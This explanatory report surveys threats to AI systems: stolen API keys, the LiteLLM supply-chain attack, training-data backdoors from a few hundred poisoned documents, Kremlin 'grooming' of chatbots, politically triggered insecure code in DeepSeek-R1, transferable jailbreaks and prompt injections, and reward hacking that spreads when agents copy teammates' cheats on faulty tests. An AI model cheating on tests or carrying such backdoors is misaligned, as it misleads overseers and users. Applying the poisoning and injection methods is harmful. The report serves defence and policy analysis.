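A single French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, relied on the second and third of these. In spring 2026 the activist targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist built a scanner that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. Another tool rotated the keys so the activist's requests blended in with those of the real owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14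 of 42 targets. Anyone tracing it from the AI company's account records would have started with innocent customers.

Attackers can find many keys in published code, where programmers have left them. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys and passwords. This takes time and computers, but the attacker doesn't need to break into a company's systems or have any prior contact with it.

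In other cases the attacker tries to break in. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that spent about two weeks in late October and early November 2026 trying to get cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. The credentials it wanted could run two of the newest frontier models through Amazon's cloud service. At one point the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It used more than 40 throwaway accounts and roughly 290 relay addresses so that no single account revealed the whole attack.

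The attack on Perplexity failed. The agent repeatedly tried to trick the company's servers into fetching an internal address that gives out cloud credentials. Perplexity's software checked the true destination at each connection and refused every time. That check is a fixed rule in ordinary code, so rewording a request doesn't get around it. Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the activity first. Two other companies, which The Hacker News doesn't name, reportedly lost cloud credentials in related attacks.

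### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program use models from many companies through a single interface. A firm that runs it as a gateway can keep its keys for all those models in one place, so anyone who breaks in could steal them all. Anthropic found several actors who used prompt injection to extract production keys from the LiteLLM set-ups of AI services. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP corrupted the software itself.

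The group reached LiteLLM through other tools that programmers trust. On 19 March it compromised Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known flaws, and on 23 March it compromised tools from the security company Checkmarx, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The Trivy compromise exposed a token for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. On 24 March two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. They stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that installed them. Each stolen token could let the attackers corrupt another package and steal more tokens, a cycle that PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says lasts as long as it keeps yielding credentials.

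PyPI's administrators removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first upload. By then, users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Programmers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so the malicious downloads equalled about 46 per cent of the roughly 258,000 installations expected in that period. They came from systems set to fetch the latest version automatically, while the others were set to use an earlier version and were unaffected. The number of victims was probably well below 119,000, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

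The response was fast partly because of luck. According to Trend Micro, a security company, the industry discovered the attack because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, users would have had much less reason to look. The first user report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and another 12 followed.

Trend Micro found that TeamPCP's campaign hit LiteLLM because it spread through programmers' tools, and that the attack exposed how AI gateways concentrate keys and cloud credentials. The group did not set out to attack AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google tracks the group as UNC6780 and regards it as financially motivated. Australian authorities arrested two alleged members in August 2026. None of this points to a state. Later attacks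 are harder to attribute because the source code of a worm linked to the group became public in May, and other attackers can now use it.

PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing any new version. A three-day wait would have protected every user from the malicious LiteLLM releases. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises users to exempt those from the wait. Waiting works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. PyPI relies on outside security researchers for much of that work, and programmers publish 700 to 800 new projects there every day.

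### One supplier and its 200 customers

A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, carried out the breach that exposed about 200 organisations through their software supplier. The supplier sold software as a service, so it ran the software on its own systems and stored its customers' data there.

After taking the customers' data, the affiliate copied a store of session tokens. A session token is a credential that a system issues after a user logs in, so that the user doesn't have to enter a password for every page. A thief who copies one may be able to enter without the password or the second check by phone. Anthropic counted over 2,100 sets of tokens from more than 40 corporate customers. The affiliate copied them in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

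A similar breach of another software supplier reached the data of thousands of organisations. The attacker used Claude to understand the supplier's login system and to build tools for exporting data from many customers at once. In a third intrusion, attackers used a developer's stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts each morning could miss such an attack until it was over.

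In these supplier breaches, the attackers mainly used AI to do their own work. The exposure was not new, since many suppliers that used no AI could already reach all their customers' data. Agents may increase this exposure because each one needs standing access to the systems it works with. The attackers also wanted the victims' AI keys. When ShinyHunters affiliates found some during an intrusion, they switched their own AI workloads to those keys, and one key helped them compromise a French retail chain.

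### Salesloft Drift and the evidence of a state link

In August 2025 an attacker stole data from many companies at once using tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift talked to visitors on companies' websites and could connect to Salesforce, where many of those companies kept their customer records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password.

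The attacker had entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, between March and June 2025. From there it moved to Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, according to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* (2025). Between 8 and 18 August it exported large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. It then searched this data for passwords and cloud keys that might open further systems, according to Google's account of the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It also read email in a very small number of Google accounts linked to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

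The attackers in the Drift case did not have to fool the chatbot, and a simple appointment form with the same permissions would have exposed the same records. The case is therefore weak evidence about the security of language models, but it counts as an attack on an AI system because the product was an AI agent with access to many companies' data.

The evidence that a state was responsible is also weak. Field Effect, a security company, wrote that Google had linked the theft to a group probably based in China, but Google's advisory calls the attacker UNC6395 and names no country or sponsor. ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, but Google did not confirm this. Cloudflare (2026), which calls the attacker GRUB1, treats the campaign as proof that "unsophisticated, individual actors" can now cause large breaches. It also found that the attacker used generative AI to pick out the most valuable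 database tables. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, says that the groups behind the shift to this kind of token theft most often want money, but it does not establish UNC6395's motive. The attacker was more likely a criminal than a state, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

### What a state could do with the same access

We can only infer from a state's conduct elsewhere how it would use this kind of access. States are known to attack through suppliers. Mandiant describes a suspected Iranian espionage group that often reaches aerospace and defence companies through less well-defended service providers. An AI supplier with access to its customers' files would serve the same purpose.

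Criminals have to turn access into money, which usually gives them away when victims receive a ransom demand, find their data for sale or get a large bill for AI use. Spies can stay hidden because they don't need to make money from their access. According to Mandiant, intruders from a suspected Chinese group remained in victims' systems for an average of 393 days in one campaign, while many organisations keep their activity records for only 90 days. Alger (2026) reported in *Chinese Hackers Targeting AI, Cyber and National Defense Research* that another group linked to China went undetected for more than a year in a campaign aimed at AI, cyber and defence research.

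A spy with access to 200 customers might take data only from the three that work for a defence ministry. A compromised AI gateway could be especially useful to the spy because the staff's questions and the models' answers pass through it. These could reveal what an organisation is planning, which code it is writing and what its lawyers are worried about. Most of this would be hard to sell but valuable to a foreign government.

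A state might also save its access for later. Cloudflare reports that Chinese groups are establishing footholds in North American telecommunications, government and IT services, and believes this suggests preparation for future disruption more than immediate espionage. A state could do the same with a shared AI supplier. It could leave altered software or hidden instructions in place until a crisis, then make many customers' agents delete records or stop work in the same hour. A state at war would have no reason to offer its victims a way to recover, unlike extortionists, whose victims pay for one.

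Stolen keys could also help a state mislead investigators. A government might use keys stolen from a company in a rival country to run an attack, hoping that the victim would blame the rival. Criminals also want to hide who they are, but few would gain from a quarrel between two governments.

These attacks are harder than they sound because companies replace keys, software updates can overwrite altered code, and a hidden instruction that works on one model may fail on the next. Each additional victim also raises the chance of discovery, so a state that wanted to stay hidden for a year would probably choose a few targets and avoid anything as conspicuous as a mass release of malware. But a state that wanted disruption might need only a few hours. Most of the 119,000 downloads of the corrupted LiteLLM could have happened before anyone at PyPI had read the first report.

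## Can a state corrupt what models learn or read?

A state can corrupt an AI system without breaking into anyone's computers. It can plant text in training data or on web pages that chatbots look up. If a model's maker is based in its territory, the state can also press the maker to shape the model itself. The maker controls everything the model learns, whereas an outsider who plants documents can't know which of them the maker will use.

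### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, so routine tests are likely to miss it. An attacker can try to create a backdoor by publishing documents in which the trigger comes just before the behaviour.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1 per cent. If so, the attack would become harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the largest was trained on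 260 billion tokens. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, even though the largest had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens:

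420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

A share of 0.1 per cent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250.

The team also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would find fine-tuning data harder to reach than the public web, and might have to infiltrate a contractor that supplies the data.

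### From test models to commercial ones

The most advanced commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, but the number of documents needed stayed about the same across the sizes tested, which gives some reason to expect the same in larger models. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used gibberish, which is easy to notice. A state would probably want something subtler, such as a coding model that adds a security flaw whenever it sees a certain company's name. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours take more documents.

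Commercial models also go through post-training, in which the maker teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. When they kept training a poisoned model on clean text alone, its backdoor slowly weakened. However, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of early training data on a model's alignment weaken in post-training but persist. That paper did not study backdoors, but its result makes it unwise to rely on later training to remove the effects of early poisoning.

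### Data that passes inspection

A company can screen its training data for harmful material, but the screen can miss subtle cases. In a stress test at Anthropic, reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model. Claude could practise against the safety screen, and after enough attempts it produced data that passed the screen and still misaligned the model, mostly through fiction and role-play. A foreign government couldn't normally practise against a company's private screen, but it could build its own and hope the two were similar.

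Testing a suspicious batch of data on its own can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

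Clarke and colleagues explain this statistically. Let *a* be the pull towards German that the model learns from the task of continuing lists, and *b* the pull it learns from the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so training on them fixes only the sum *a* + *b*, and it tends to increase *a* rather than *b*. Nothing then pulls the model towards German when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which pushes *a* towards zero and leaves *b* to account for the German.

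A harmful trait showed a similar but weaker effect. The researchers trained the model on examples of cheating to pass a grading script, each paired with an instruction saying that only the script mattered. With the poisoned examples alone, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned when it was given that instruction, about the same as before training. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent.

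These were fine-tuning experiments on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, which an outside attacker would struggle to arrange. A supplier of training data could arrange this match more easily, and a customer who tested each delivery separately might approve them all.

### The Pravda network

The most closely studied web pages that chatbots look up belong to the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites that pose as news outlets and repeat pro-Russian claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez reported for NewsGuard in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (2026) that the network had nearly 300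 active sites a year later and had published 6.3 million articles in 2025. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia pages have also cited the network. These citations give the network's claims another possible way into training data.

NewsGuard's 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. According to NewsGuard, Russia plants falsehoods so that models will learn them in training or find them in searches, a tactic the audit called "grooming".

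Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one included a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign.

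### Why the audits disagree

Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard puts each false claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a propagandist's request for misinformation. Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods in response to 3 per cent of neutral questions, 15 per cent of leading questions and 40 per cent of propagandists' requests. An audit with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 19 per cent. If 90 per cent of users' questions were neutral, 9 per cent leading and 1 per cent propagandists' requests, users would get falsehoods about 4 per cent of the time.

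Auditors also count failures differently. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). About 17 per cent of the answers supported the claims. Another 31 per cent used them without naming their origin, and counting these as failures raises the failure rate to about 48 per cent.

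The obscurity of the topic also matters. In the Harvard study, the 34 citations of Pravda sites came from questions about narrow claims, not from questions about broad claims that mainstream media had already debunked. The researchers conclude that "data voids" explain the citations better than successful manipulation does. Data voids are topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists.

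But a state can create a data void by inventing an event. Russian state media reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. This had not happened, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report. When researchers asked Mistral Large, a French model, about the capture eight times, the model sometimes found no evidence of it and sometimes presented it as fact. This example is from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit that tested models only on data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral in 71 per cent, though many of those answers included a caveat. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent.

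The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Russian propaganda. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

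Greene and Shapiro give the best available estimate for everyday questions about the war, partly because smaller audits are less precise. In April 2026, Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 typical-user prompts (15 per cent), up from lower rates in earlier audits. With so few prompts, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 36 per cent. The data-void audit is a better guide to what a state can achieve when it picks the topic, because a propagandist can choose claims too obscure for journalists to debunk.

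Blocking known propaganda sites may not stop a model from agreeing with false claims. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose searches turned up those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claims did not clearly change, though the test was too small to be conclusive.

### Security tests of Chinese models

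A government with power over a model's maker can influence the model through the company, without secretly tampering with the training data. Most of the public testing has been on Chinese open models, which firms around the world download and build on. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the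 American ones.

The American government has an interest in these results. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used them to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Weak defences also differ from a backdoor because any attacker can exploit them, including China's rivals. And not all Chinese models have them. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, and none succeeded. The model also withstood more automated attacks than the other open models, though fewer than closed American ones. Its resistance is evidence against a Chinese policy of making models easy to hijack.

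### A backdoor or a side effect?

The American security company CrowdStrike found something closer to a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in irrelevant details about the customer, such as who ran the organisation or where it was based. It repeated each combination five times, for 30,250 requests in all. With no such details, 19 per cent of the code had security flaws, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's figure rose to 27.2 per cent. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

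An increase from 19 to 27.2 per cent means about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. Another AI model graded the code. When CrowdStrike checked 85 of its verdicts against a person's, the model had identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. Chance is a poor explanation for why several of the worst of the 121 variations were topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, although with that many variations, chance alone would make a few look worse than the rest.

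CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Those associations could then have made its work worse on unrelated tasks. Researchers have seen a similar effect in other models, where training on one narrow bad behaviour led to bad behaviour elsewhere.

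The pattern fits an accident better than a plan. A saboteur would want a reliable effect and a trigger that nobody else would try. But DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote sound code for Tibet, and the triggers were among the first words a Western tester would think of. The test can't rule out sabotage, though, because a weak effect is easier to deny. The model's refusals look more deliberate. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after drawing up a full plan for the task. CrowdStrike had downloaded the model and run it without outside filters, so the refusals came from the model itself.

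A software firm in Tibet faces much the same risk whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. The cause matters more to a government deciding how to respond, because a company can fix an accidental flaw once somebody reports it but may hide a deliberate backdoor better next time.

### What investigators have caught outside the laboratory

Researchers have repeatedly built backdoors into models in laboratories, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a state planted one in a commercial model. This is only weakly reassuring, because a good backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses its trigger, and AI companies rarely let outsiders inspect their training data. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found in 2025 that almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. It also concluded that limited access to data made it impossible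 to tell whether grooming, the practice of publishing content online to influence what models say, was happening on a large scale.

Investigators do have evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Bloomberg described 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions for its work on Kremlin disinformation campaigns. The firm planned networks of websites, some modelled on Wikipedia, to influence search engines and chatbots. It planned about 200,000 pages for Germany. At least three of the imitation encyclopaedias went online before their hosting company blocked them. The firm may have overstated what it could deliver, since Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

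The German plan called for 800 times as many pages as the 250 documents that were enough in the laboratory, but the two numbers are hard to compare. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger and the same kind of gibberish in every document, so the model had one simple pattern to learn. Pages about many politicians and events contain no such pattern. The people writing them would also want to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, which millions of other documents also influence.

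## Why would many AI systems fail at the same time?

A false page on the open web can enter the training data of many companies and give rival models the same fault. That fault makes them fail together only if something, such as an unusual event or a deliberate attack, triggers it in all of them at about the same time. Agents can also pass bad behaviour to one another, and a breakdown at a shared supplier can stop products whose models have no fault.

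### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On the first leaderboard, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

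Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But a Google model and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

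One possible reason is that, as models improve, they lose their individual mistakes faster than the ones they share with other models. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes this. Suppose an early model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, 10 of them because of misconceptions that all models share, and a later model gets 10 wrong, 6 of them because of shared misconceptions. Shared errors have risen from a third of the total to 60 per cent, but there are fewer of them. Better models can therefore have more correlated errors and still fail together less often.

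### Where shared mistakes come from

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The paper suggests that the errors are correlated because the makers train on much the same public web text, shape their models with similar human feedback and use the same underlying design, the transformer. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, can also pass on mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists distillation among the possible sources of hidden dependence between models.

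Outsiders mostly have to infer these causes, because companies rarely reveal what they trained on. The experiments by Bommasani and colleagues provide some direct evidence that shared data plays a role. Other evidence suggests that design matters too. In a text-labelling task in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the errors of different generative models overlapped by 52 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent expected if the errors had been unrelated. Their errors overlapped less with those of RoBERTa, an older type of model that analyses text but doesn't generate it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found little variety among the answers of 38 models from 20 providers, and they suspect that the makers' data and methods have converged.

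Models are sometimes marked wrong on the same question because they all follow the same convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models answered a chemistry question with 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the answer key gave the quantity per gram. Such an answer could still cause errors if the next program in a chain required a per-gram value.

### Shared faults or hard questions?

Two models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and each of two unrelated models gets 10 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Each is wrong 30 per cent of the time overall, so a simple calculation predicts that both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of questions. The true figure is

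½ × (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13

The extra 4 percentage points come from the questions, without any link between the models.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the 2025 study. When they adjusted for question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply and in some cases became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models got wrong because of a shared misconception would be counted as hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the leaderboards can't show which explanation is right.

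Later measurements still find that models often fail together. When *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) corrected for each question's average score over 62 tasks, the mean correlation among a group of leading models fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about twice the rate Chen predicted from how often pairs failed together. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

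When every model fails on the same problem, the people who depend on these systems face a joint failure, whatever the cause. The right remedy still depends on the cause, because training models on more varied data may correct a shared misconception but won't make a hard problem easy.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items. If two checkers each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

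*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

When two AI checkers both accept a false claim, an operator who sees them agree has no warning that both are wrong. If each checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims (*p* = 0.1) and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 per cent. The share rises to 3.3 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2 per cent if the correlation is 0.36. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured average correlations of 0.26 for pairs of open models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, using a method that reads a model's internal activity. In that paper, choosing different families cut the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another version of the method the share rose slightly.

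These studies measured ordinary errors in tests, and none recorded organisations failing together. Normally, a bank's model and a hospital's model handle different problems, so their shared flaws show up at different times. The danger is greater when one event gives many systems the same unfamiliar problem. For example, a new kind of payment fraud might get past the models of several banks in the same week.

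### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attacker can create the trigger and choose when to use it. How many systems fail depends partly on whether an input built to defeat one model also defeats others, which is called transfer. In 2023 researchers built jailbreaks on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial ones. The jailbreaks worked more than 45 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and more than 85 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). Krishnan and colleagues cited this experiment as a sign of shared faults. It also showed that attackers could practise on a downloaded model, where no company would see their failed attempts.

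Attacks seem to transfer partly because models process text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models by their internal representations, the patterns of numbers that a model computes from a text. Whenever two models had very similar representations, jailbreaks transferred well between them. Strong jailbreaks also worked on both models in some less similar pairs.

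The largest recent measurement of how well attacks transfer between models comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents with planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 13 models were hijacked at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open Chinese model, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the most transferable attacks may exploit weaknesses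 that many models share in how they follow instructions.

These transfer rates may be too high. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have favoured attacks that work on several. They also saw the agent's whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, which a real attacker could rarely see.

Newer tests show large differences between models. In October 2026, *Heads of Security* reported results for fixed sets of 100 attacks, written by attacker models that had been trained against a small open model. The most successful set worked 91 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but no set worked more than 3 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 or on the GPT-5 variants at a medium reasoning setting. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, as many as 45 per cent of the attacks worked at a low reasoning setting, but at most 3 per cent worked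 at a medium one. Two firms that rent the same model may therefore face very different risks if they use different reasoning settings. Schneier's post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from another benchmark, on which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna.

Old attacks also become less effective. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that all 40 attempts to reproduce well-known published techniques on newer models failed.

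A single published attack that defeats every leading model, as one did in 2023, now looks less likely. A state might still spend months developing an attack against the best-defended model and find that it also works on many weaker ones. Low success rates for reused attacks don't rule this out, because a state would write new ones for its targets. All this evidence comes from deliberate attacks in tests. The closest real-world case is GTG-50020's campaign against about thirty AI companies, but Anthropic's account doesn't show how much the actor relied on weaknesses shared across models.

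### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can fail one after another because each reads what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan before collecting the data. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault.

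In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they can learn a method that passes the test even from a rejected cheat.

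In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether anyone had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always worked honestly. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12 per cent.

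This is contagion because the behaviour spread through the connections between agents. In a common shock, the faulty test alone would have led agents across the network to cheat, whoever their neighbours were. But when Vaid gave agents in teams of 256 the same kind of task with an empty record, only 2 of 159 cheated. On its own, the gap between 44 and 2 per cent would be weaker evidence, since neighbours might behave alike for other reasons. Vaid controlled what each agent saw in the team experiments, which rules out most of those reasons.

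A shared model still matters because it can make every agent susceptible to the same bad example. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Mixing it with other models in a network might slow the spread of cheating, but Vaid did not test this. Claude models may not always be more resistant than others. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

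The effect also has limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. No hostile outsider took part, though a state that could write to a company's shared record might be able to plant a bad example in the same way.

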